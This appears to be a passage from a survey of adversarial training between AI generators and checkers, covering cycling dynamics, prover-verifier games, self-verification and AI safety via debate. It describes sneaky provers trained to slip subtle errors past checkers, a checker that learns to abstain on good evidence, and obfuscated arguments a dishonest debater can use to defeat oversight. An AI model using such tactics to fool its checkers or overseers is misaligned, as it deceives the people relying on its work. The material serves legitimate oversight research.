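Hsieh and colleagues prove that gradient, extragradient and optimistic methods can all end up on a loop that contains no stationary point, and so no equilibrium of any kind. Their proof covers noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink over time. Changing the bilinear game slightly shows how this happens. Let

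f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

with ε small and positive. The only stationary point is still x = y = 0. Near it, the new term pushes the pair outward, because the checker gains by moving y away from zero. Far from it, the y⁴ term pushes the pair back in. The two effects balance at a distance of about 1.15, so with very small steps the pair ends up circling there, wherever else it starts.

Extragradient steps pull the pair inward, but the pull weakens as the steps get smaller. With ε = 0.2 and steps of 0.1, the pair still circles at a distance of about 0.8. A method that works on xy can therefore fail on an almost identical game, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against using bilinear games to judge training methods for GANs.

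*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games that are bilinear in the players' outputs but not in their weights, similar to how GANs compete through the pictures they produce. Depending on the game, training can cycle, repeatedly return close to its starting point, or settle at a point that isn't a solution of the game. A substantial set of starting points leads to this last outcome.

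### Cycles in the inspection game

The inspection game, in which 10% of outputs are shortcuts and the checker checks 25% of them at equilibrium, has the same rotation. Suppose each player gradually shifts probability towards the action that currently pays more. Replicator dynamics is a standard model of this, in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. If s is the share of shortcuts and q the share of outputs checked, then

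rate of change of s = s(1 − s)(2 − 8q)

rate of change of q = q(1 − q)(10s − 1).

The shortcut rate, s, rises when the checker checks less than 25% of outputs, and the checking rate, q, rises when shortcuts exceed 10%. Under these equations, s(1 − s)⁹q²(1 − q)⁶ stays constant during training. This quantity is largest at the equilibrium, so a pair that starts anywhere else, with both rates between 0 and 100%, follows a closed loop around the equilibrium.

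If the pair starts with 30% shortcuts and 25% checking, shortcuts swing between about 1.4% and 30%, and checking between about 7% and 51%. Reliability is 76% when shortcuts peak and 99% when they are rarest. Over a full loop, shortcuts and checking average exactly their equilibrium rates, and overall reliability is the equilibrium's 92.3%, so an owner who looks only at long-run averages would miss the periods of low reliability.

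Damping turns the loop into an inward spiral. Suppose each player's objective includes a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a starting strategy that picks each action half the time. The eigenvalues then gain a real part of −β, so the strategies spiral inward, but the penalty also changes the point where they settle.

| Weight β | Shortcuts where the pair settles | Outputs checked | Size of each turn relative to the last |
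|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never settles | Never settles | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 28% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 52% | 1% |

With β = 1, the pair settles within about one turn, but the checker then checks twice as much as in the original equilibrium. The gradient penalty in the Dirac-GAN does not shift the equilibrium, because the penalty is zero there.

The owner can also end the cycle by fixing the checking rate. At 26%, just above the threshold, shortcuts die out, but they take about 30 units of time to fall from 10% to 1%, compared with about 5.4 for a small loop around the equilibrium. At 30%, the generator learns much faster, and the same fall takes only 6 units.

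### Results for language-model games

Recent convergence theorems for language models mostly concern games between two generators. In Nash learning from human feedback, each player is a model that answers prompts, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. Unlike a single reward score, this payoff can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

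Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) analyse an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, a rule that behaves like replicator dynamics when its steps are very small, in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They prove that the players' latest strategies converge to an equilibrium of the original game and that, after an initial period, the error shrinks by a constant proportion at each step. Methods that rely on a penalty converge to a shifted equilibrium instead, as in the inspection game.

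The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. This is plausible for a short list of good answers but not for everything a language model could write. If one answer does worse than another against every opponent, it has zero probability in every equilibrium.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most such analyses also assume that the preference game is fixed and known. A model that learns from people's comparisons must discover the payoffs as it trains, and the paper argues that this requires deliberate exploration. If the judge is a checker that is also being trained, the generators' payoffs change over time, so a theorem about a fixed game no longer applies.

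### Conditions for stability

Training curves can reveal some failures of these conditions, but a flat curve doesn't show that a pair has reached a Nash equilibrium. The owner can test for an equilibrium by freezing each player in turn and training the other.

| Source of stability | What it assumes | How failure shows in training curves |
|---|---|---|
| Small simultaneous steps | The gradients pull towards the equilibrium, and training starts nearby | Both losses swing back and forth, and the swings grow |
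| Extragradient or optimistic steps | The game is close to bilinear, and the gradients have little noise | Swings shrink at first, then continue at a steady size |
| Gradient penalty on the checker | The generator can match the data, and the checker can detect any mismatch | The checker's gradient at real data stays large, and output quality rises and falls |
| Faster learning for the checker | The checker has a stable best response that changes smoothly with the generator | The checker's loss jumps after small changes in the generator |
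| KL penalty on both players | The penalty is strong enough to stop the cycling but weak enough to leave the equilibrium nearly unchanged | If too weak, rates of error and checking cycle; if too strong, the curves flatten at the wrong rates |
| Fixed checking rate | The rate is high enough to deter shortcuts, and the generator adapts to it | Shortcuts level off or increase instead of dying out |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | The payoffs are fixed, and some equilibrium uses every action | Progress slows or stalls as some actions' probabilities approach zero |

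## Training language models against learned checkers

Language models meet few of the conditions for stability in the table above, so researchers have developed training procedures largely by experiment. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted Anil and colleagues' game to train large models to write solutions that small models can check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

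"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" starts from a problem in ordinary training. A model rewarded only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems wrote longer solutions that worked each problem in several ways and eventually became unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

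### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small checker

The training problems have known numerical answers, so a program can label any solution as correct or incorrect. The prover and the checker both come from the GPT-4 family, but OpenAI used far less computation to pretrain the checker, typically about a thousandth as much. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Before the first round, split the problems into two halves, one for each player, so that the two never train on the same problem.
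2. Train the checker from its starting weights on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. The solutions come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each.
3. Train the prover from its starting weights by reinforcement learning against the frozen checker. One model plays two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that score highly, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that score highly.
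4. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Add the new solutions to the checker's training data and repeat from step 2.

Only the collection of solutions passes from one round to the next. In each round the prover adapts to a fixed checker. This arrangement imitates the order of play that worked best among the eight that Anil and colleagues compared. The helpful prover and the checker both gain when a correct solution gets a high score. The sneaky prover gains from the checker's mistakes, so it is the checker's opponent.

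### Why a high score can't be the whole reward

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. The simplest is the checker's score alone, with no roles. The second, a "correctness-gated" reward, equals the score if the solution fits the prover's role and −2 otherwise. The third, a "signed" reward, compares each score with the average for the same problem. A solution that scores below average gets −1. For one that scores above average, the reward is the difference from the average, made negative if the solution doesn't fit the role.

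The table applies the three rewards to four solutions by a helpful prover, whose average score is zero.

| Solution | Checker's score | Score alone | Correctness-gated | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

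If the prover is rewarded only for the checker's score, a convincing mistake gets a higher reward than a clumsy correct solution. In these runs, each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The checker then trained on the prover's mistakes, and later provers generally needed more steps to fool it. However, a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

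Another weakness of this game is that the checker can be useless at equilibrium. Suppose the checker gives every solution the top score and the prover always answers correctly. The prover can't raise its score, and the checker makes no errors on the solutions it receives. If ties are broken in the checker's favour, this is an equilibrium even when the checker leads, because no player has a reason to show it a wrong solution. Adding a sneaky prover removes this equilibrium, because the sneaky prover earns reward by finding wrong solutions that score well.

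The correctness-gated reward fits the theory best but worked less well in training than the signed reward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the checker could recognise the sneaky prover without finding its mistakes. To test how different the styles were, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It succeeded throughout training under the correctness-gated reward. Under the signed reward, it was almost always right by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last.

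The signed reward may keep the styles closer because it prioritizes convincingness over fitting the role. In the table, a convincing mistake loses 0.5, while an unconvincing correct solution loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues note that they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated version.

### What the checkers and human readers caught

Kirchner and colleagues tested the finished checkers by freezing them and training new sneaky provers against them, using each of the three rewards. These attackers needed more steps to succeed against checkers from later rounds. When the checker had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against checkers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4. The tests cover only these attacks, and a different attacker might have found other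 mistakes.

The mistakes also became harder to see. In one solution from late in training, the sneaky prover had to work out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400 and costs $50. It divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons instead of three. Every later step followed correctly from that error.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions under the 45-second limit. By the last round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, though the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a model trained only for correctness, and this loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

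The evidence that people find sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study of ten contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call their study potentially flawed.

### How large the checker should be

The procedure worked only when the checker was considerably weaker than the prover, but not too weak.

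| Checker's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed longer to succeed in later rounds |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to read, and the checker didn't become more robust |

A very small checker may be unable to follow any correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself. A checker as capable as the prover may also be able to follow convoluted solutions, so the prover would have little incentive to simplify them.

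These limits may not apply elsewhere. The researchers tuned the mixture of old solutions using a checker at 1/1,000 and reused that mixture at other sizes, so the smallest and largest checkers might have succeeded with better settings. Kim and Lee later reported stable training with a checker that had about a fifth as many parameters as its opponent, though parameter counts and pretraining compute aren't directly comparable.

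### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, like Anil and colleagues', ties equilibrium to completeness and soundness when the checker leads. It requires the reward to be higher for any solution that fits the prover's role than for any that doesn't, and to increase with the score among solutions that fit.

The proof of soundness is by contradiction. Suppose the checker makes no errors on the solutions it receives at equilibrium, but would give some other incorrect solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to that solution, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

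This argument again requires a checker with an error-free rule. The proof implicitly assumes that one exists, while Kim and Lee state this assumption in their version.

Without such a rule, an equilibrium can be unsound. Suppose a checker can detect faulty arithmetic but can't tell whether a solution has misread the question. The helpful prover always sends correct solutions with valid arithmetic. The sneaky prover can send a misreading with valid arithmetic on half of the problems, but can only send faulty arithmetic on the rest. If the roles are equally common, three quarters of all solutions have valid arithmetic, and two thirds of those are correct. The checker's best strategy is to give every solution with valid arithmetic a 67% probability of being correct and every other solution 0%. No player can do better, so this is an equilibrium with the checker leading. It is unsound because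 the checker gives the misreadings the same score as the correct solutions.

The theorem also assumes that the prover can choose any text, so it can always produce a correct solution, and soundness holds against every possible wrong one. A real prover can't solve every problem. Training against it reveals only the checker's mistakes that it can find, and a stronger prover may find more.

The signed reward, which worked best in the experiments, lacks the first required property. In the table of rewards, the convincing mistake gets a higher reward than the unconvincing correct solution. The theorem therefore helps explain the design but gives no guarantee for the systems Kirchner and colleagues trained.

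### Separating the solver from the translator

One possible cause of the legibility tax is that the prover must use the same text to work out its solution and to prove it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution, and Kim and Lee designed a game based on this idea.

A solver is first trained to give correct answers and then frozen. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's working as a convincing proof of the same answer. A sneaky translator is also given the correct answer and writes a proof of a different one. The checker learns to tell whether the answer in each proof is correct. As before, training runs in rounds and includes solutions from earlier rounds.

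Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require the checker to accept the proof whenever the answer is correct. A system can therefore be complete even if its solver sometimes fails. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator produces an argument for a false answer, so its objective conflicts with the checker's, as the sneaky translator's does.

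The paper's theorem relates equilibrium to completeness, soundness and faithful translation, but training uses a different reward. In the theorem, the faithful translator is rewarded for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, but it is never rewarded for this in training.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model, as the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the checker. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

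| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is about one problem.

The 22.3% figure is a poor measure of the original method because Kim and Lee changed the models, the checker's loss, the prompts and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also point out that their prover wrote its proof without working through the problem first, while the translator could read the solver's full working. The missing chain of thought might explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the original prover reason privately before writing its proof.

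Kim and Lee didn't ask people to judge the proofs. The proofs became shorter and better organised, but one of their examples shows why that isn't enough to make them easy to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. In the last round, the faithful translator calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps but answers 126. The proofs differ mainly in the final number, so the checker has to do the addition itself.

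### Training the generator and the checker together

The methods described so far need a sneaky player whose only purpose is to produce mistakes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 leave out this player. They train both the generator and the checker with reinforcement learning, and the checker learns from the generator's ordinary mistakes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *STRIDE* and compare it with RL Tango, a 2025 method by another group. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a single model as both generator and checker in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*.

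| Method | The generator earns reward for | The checker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| RL Tango, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | A correct final answer, and steps that the checker judges correct | The right verdict on the whole solution |
| STRIDE | A correct final answer | The right verdict on the whole solution |
| Self-verification | A correct final answer | The right verdict on the model's own answer |

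RL Tango, STRIDE and self-verification all take their ground truth from the known final answers to the training problems. None of the games is zero-sum, because both players can earn full reward when the generator is correct and the checker recognises it. RL Tango leaves some conflict of interest, since the generator also gains when the checker approves a faulty step. In STRIDE and self-verification, the generator gains nothing by fooling the checker, because its reward doesn't depend on the checker's verdict.

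STRIDE's checker influences the generator through written comments. When the generator fails and the checker correctly judges the solution to be wrong, STRIDE restarts the generator from the first step the checker flagged and from each earlier step, with the checker's comments in the prompt. Of every 13 parts of the training schedule, nine train the generator in the ordinary way, three train the checker and one uses these restarts.

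Zhang and colleagues report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Final-answer reward only | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| RL Tango | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| STRIDE | 51.1% | 36.0% |

The comparison has limits. Zhang and colleagues took the Qwen figures for the other methods from RL Tango's paper instead of rerunning those methods. On the Llama model, about four fifths of STRIDE's lead over RL Tango comes from three more correct answers on two 30-problem competition exams.

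On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 74.6% with the final-answer reward alone, 79.1% with restarts but no comments, and 84.6% with both. When Zhang and colleagues added the checker's step scores to the generator's reward, accuracy fell to 82.6%, which supports their claim that step scores can conflict with the final answer. They also claim that RL Tango is unstable, but it competes with their own method.

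They also say that a bad comment can't harm the generator, because if every restart fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the weights don't change. But some attempts may succeed despite a bad comment, or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the generator learns from those attempts. Rewarding only final answers keeps the checker from directly rewarding mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that every update helps.

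### One model that judges its own answers

In self-verification training, the model answers a problem, a program labels the answer correct or incorrect, and the model earns reward for predicting the label. Each batch has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues trained some models only to answer, some only to judge, and some to alternate between the two. The table gives average accuracy at answering problems from six mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

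| Model size | Answering only | Judging only | Alternating | Length, answering only | Length, judging only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answered questions about as well as models trained to answer them, and gave much shorter responses. Results were mixed at the largest size. On one exam, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to answer.

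Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer doesn't improve a model's judgement, but their largest model is an exception. They had each model judge another model's solutions. Training the smallest model to answer raised its judging accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training it to judge raised accuracy to 62.3%. The largest model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% with training to answer and to 69.5% with training to judge.

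Using one model to both answer and judge also makes it harder to treat the two kinds of error as independent, which Aksu's formula for reliability requires. A model that misreads a question when answering may misread it the same way when judging. The model's verdicts still contained some new information. For the smallest model, trained only to judge, combining its verdicts with a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%.

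### A checker that learns to abstain too often

A checker can also fail by rejecting good outputs. This happened in DAC ("Divide and Cooperate"), a method described in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. A searcher gathers documents, and a second model checks this evidence by either answering from it or abstaining. An outside program decides whether the evidence was sufficient and the answer correct.

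| Evidence and response | Searcher | Answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient, wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient, abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient, abstains | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient, answers | 0 | 0 |

As in the accept-or-reject table, the payoffs form the corners of a square, so the game is mixed-motive. The model can easily earn reward by abstaining when the evidence is insufficient, but when the evidence is sufficient, it earns reward only by answering correctly. If most of the sufficient evidence in training is easy to use, the model may learn to abstain whenever the evidence is difficult. The searcher then earns no reward for finding difficult but useful documents.

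The remedy is to add irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence during training, so that the model practises finding the answer among them. The theory behind this has a helpful searcher, which supplies easy evidence, and a sneaky one, which supplies sufficient but difficult evidence and is rewarded if the answering model rejects it. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover does the reverse and tries to get bad work accepted. Nobody trained the sneaky searcher, so the irrelevant documents take its place.

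In the simplest version of this game, the answering model commits first to the hardest evidence it will accept. Let α be the weight of insufficient examples in its training, γ the weight of the sneaky searcher's difficult examples, and c the chance of answering correctly from the hardest evidence. The model does best to accept everything if γc > α, and only the easiest evidence if γc < α. With c = 0.5, accepting everything is better when the difficult examples have more than twice the weight of the insufficient ones. But a model that accepts everything never abstains, even when it should. The more general version allows thresholds between these two extremes.

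DAC answered an average of 42.3% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks with one 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.2% and 45.6%. Leaving out the irrelevant documents lowered accuracy on the newer model by 2.6 points. The program that judged the evidence mostly looked for the known answer in the documents, so it could count a chance mention as sufficient or miss evidence that worded the answer differently.

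### Stabilisers and signs of collapse

The table lists the main ways in which these methods keep training stable.

| Stabiliser | How the methods use it | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past opponents | The checker trains on solutions from all earlier rounds | The checker forgets old mistakes, and the pair cycles |
| Fresh starts | Each round begins from the starting weights | Damage from one round carries over to the next |
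| KL penalty | The prover loses reward for moving away from its starting model | The prover drifts into unreadable text |
| Early stopping | A round ends once the sneaky player succeeds | The prover keeps exploiting a beaten checker |
| Balanced examples | The checker sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions | The checker gives every solution the same verdict |
| Difficult but sufficient evidence | Training adds irrelevant documents | The checker rejects good work |

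Replay counters the cycling seen in the solving-and-guessing game, where each player responded only to the other's latest action. Kirchner and colleagues gave every past round an equal share of the checker's training data. Kim and Lee instead doubled the weight with each round, so the latest round makes up at least half. Neither paper reports a run without replay, so the closest evidence of its effect comes from RARO, which was less accurate without its store of old answers.

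The KL penalties were probably too small to keep the prover near its starting point on their own. Kim and Lee used β = 0.001. With that value, the formula for regularised equilibria implies that if one response's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's would eventually rise to about 22,000 times its starting value. Early stopping and fresh starts probably did more to limit the drift.

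Several signs can warn an engineer that training is failing:

- The checker's scores rise while the generator's accuracy falls. This happened to the helpful prover late in each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one.
- A very small classifier can tell the helpful and sneaky provers apart, so the checker may be learning style instead of correctness.
- New attackers no longer need more steps to beat each new checker.
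- The sneaky player stops succeeding at all. Kim and Lee ended their version of the original game at round 4 for this reason. The checker may have become robust, but the attacker may also have been too weak to test it.
- The text becomes repetitive or irrelevant. With the smallest checker, one prover repeatedly promised to define "useful concepts" and then answered a question about a man's age with "385 dollars".
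- The answering model abstains more often on evidence that is sufficient.

An engineer can see the first sign only by measuring correctness separately from the checker's score. An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) is designed to allow this. A language model replaces each digit of a number according to a rule, and the checker examines only the end of the answer. A second program checks every digit, so the researchers can compare the reward with the true accuracy throughout training. In their proposed method, the true labels affect training only through audits.

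## Adding a second generator or further rounds of questions

The training methods in the previous section rely on problems with known answers, which show when the checker is wrong. Many questions have no known answer, and the checker may be too weak to judge a proposed answer. A designer can then add a second generator and reward it for exposing the first one's mistakes. The two generators play a zero-sum game against each other, while the checker only has to reach the right verdict.

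### Debate

The best-known version is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two generators each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The checker, usually a person, decides which generator gave the most useful true information. Each generator tries to maximise its chance of winning. Both may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie.

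Suppose two generators, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The checker doesn't have to weigh every argument for every destination, because each generator raises the strongest point against the other's case.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. For any such problem, a designer can choose a fast (polynomial-time) checker so that perfect play in a debate leads to the right answer. A fast checker that reads a single proof, with no opponent to challenge it, can handle only problems in NP, whose correct answers have short proofs.

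For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one too many. She must give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The checker only has to add the counts and test that number.

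The theorem assumes that the generators have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the checker judges the finished debate without mistakes. A human judge may instead favour what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with a neural network as the checker and pictures of handwritten digits. One generator argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the checker. When the checker saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the generators chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the checker chose among ten digits without the debate and between two with it. But the honest generator got credit for a picture only if it beat all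 nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest generator won only 74.4% of the time.

Training may also cycle, as it did in the inspection game. Once both generators are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them can then gain by lying again.

### Flaws that neither generator can find

Real generators have limited computing power, which gives a dishonest one another way to win. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number N is prime, when it is the product of two primes. Both generators know from a fast test that N isn't prime. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. One of these ten claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring N, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

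If Bob challenges a range at random, he picks a true claim nine times in ten. Even when he picks the false one, Alice can divide that range into ten again. After three divisions, his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in 1,000.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. The checker can't simply reject long arguments, because honest arguments may also need many steps. Every step the checker examines in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

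### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by removing the repeated division. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the checker examines only that step. The honest generator can always win with little more computation than it takes to solve the task, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

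That result assumes people always give the same judgement on the same question. A second version allows for disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study she considers flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the checker's owner puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

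Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument. Let K be the largest factor by which an error in the individual judgements can grow in the final result. The number of judgements the checker needs grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even when K is 1, the published protocol takes a constant but large number of samples of the disputed step, roughly 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the proof they formalised in Lean.

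The more demanding requirement is that Alice must produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. A generator may be able to identify the right answer without being able to write such an argument. Both generators must also predict human judgements accurately, and the theorems don't cover judgements that are systematically wrong.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate keeps the repeated division but gives Bob an easier task. He only has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the flaw, and Alice has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

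We can follow one round with the number N. Bob has already put the probability that N is prime at 0.

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. Here she says that it is too low.
2. She divides the claim into subclaims, in this case one for each of the ten ranges.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one.
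4. The protocol draws a combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true. Alice receives 1 if it would be true and 0 if not, minus Bob's earlier estimate. The sign is reversed if she said "too high", and she gets nothing if she said "about right". The protocol multiplies the result by a weight for the round, and Bob gets the opposite amount.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, where she can challenge Bob's probability for it, which is 90%.

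Every combination that Bob allows makes N composite, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. If she can't tell which range contains the factor, the subclaim she chooses in step 5 is true nine times in ten. Suppose the next round settles it. By saying that 90% is too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times for every time she lost 0.9, which averages zero. Bob has held his position without finding the factor. (He needs to give probabilities for combinations. If he treated the ranges as independent, each with a 90% chance of having no factor, N would come out prime 35% of the time, which would contradict his estimate of 0.)

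But a dishonest Bob could give the same numbers if N really were prime. Each of his ten probabilities would then be only 10 percentage points too low, but his estimate for the main claim would be completely wrong. An honest Alice would earn very little for pointing this out.

The paper therefore assumes stability. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the answer to the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If the main claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If all ten are true but the main claim needs only six of them, ρ is 2, because at least five answers must be wrong to change the result. To keep his estimate for the main claim at 0 in this second case, Bob would have to give some true subclaim a probability of 50% or less, a much larger error for Alice to exploit.

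The weights grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so that Alice gains more from exposing Bob than she lost in earlier rounds. If the argument divides d times, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three divisions, this minimum is 1/16 when ρ is 2 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, which would be a very weak training signal.

The result covers approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads, because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. At every such equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if two conditions each hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1): she can answer every subclaim, and her divisions are stable. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 2 and three divisions, each condition can fail on at most one question in 1,600.

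Stability protects honest arguments from being rejected. Without it, an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. But Bob's computation may grow eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, or about a billionfold for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The theorem has changed since the first preprint, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities and contained an error that the July 2026 revision corrects.

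### One prover or several

A checker can also question a single prover over many rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day compare this design with others in one framework. The last column of the table gives the class of problems each design can decide in theory, from smallest to largest.

| Design | Provers | Exchange | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
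| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Two | Two rounds | MA (like NP, but the checker can use randomness) |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, with the same payoff | Many rounds | NEXP (proofs may be exponentially long) |

On this measure, a checker that can ask one prover a long series of questions gains nothing from a second, opposed prover. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classical results for a single prover fail when correctness depends on a "black box", such as human judgement, that the checker can consult but can't inspect, while their own theorems for competing provers still hold. The case for a second generator is therefore strongest when correctness depends on human judgement.

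In the multi-prover version, the two provers don't compete. They can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during questioning, so the checker can compare their answers for inconsistencies. Hammond and Adam-Day's theorem for one prover and worst-case payoffs carries over, with the checker still leading. The equilibrium is now correlated, because the provers can coordinate through a shared random signal.

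In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the checker had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure, which its network was too limited to do alone. Questioning one prover over several rounds worked very well, but debate and the multi-prover version brought no improvement. The checker can solve this task by picking a point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that this method is harder to learn with two provers.

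The second experiment used Python programs, half of which had a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the checker. Every design beat a checker trained alone, and the one-prover and two-prover versions of neural interactive proofs improved accuracy most, by around 11%. The debate checker rejected too many programs, and training it only on conversations that ended in a correct verdict made this worse.

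Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced some of the checker's verdicts with the true labels during training. Debate now did particularly well at avoiding programs that the checker got wrong every time. The checker trained alone also became much more accurate, so a weak baseline probably accounts for some of the original gains.

### Paying two provers separately

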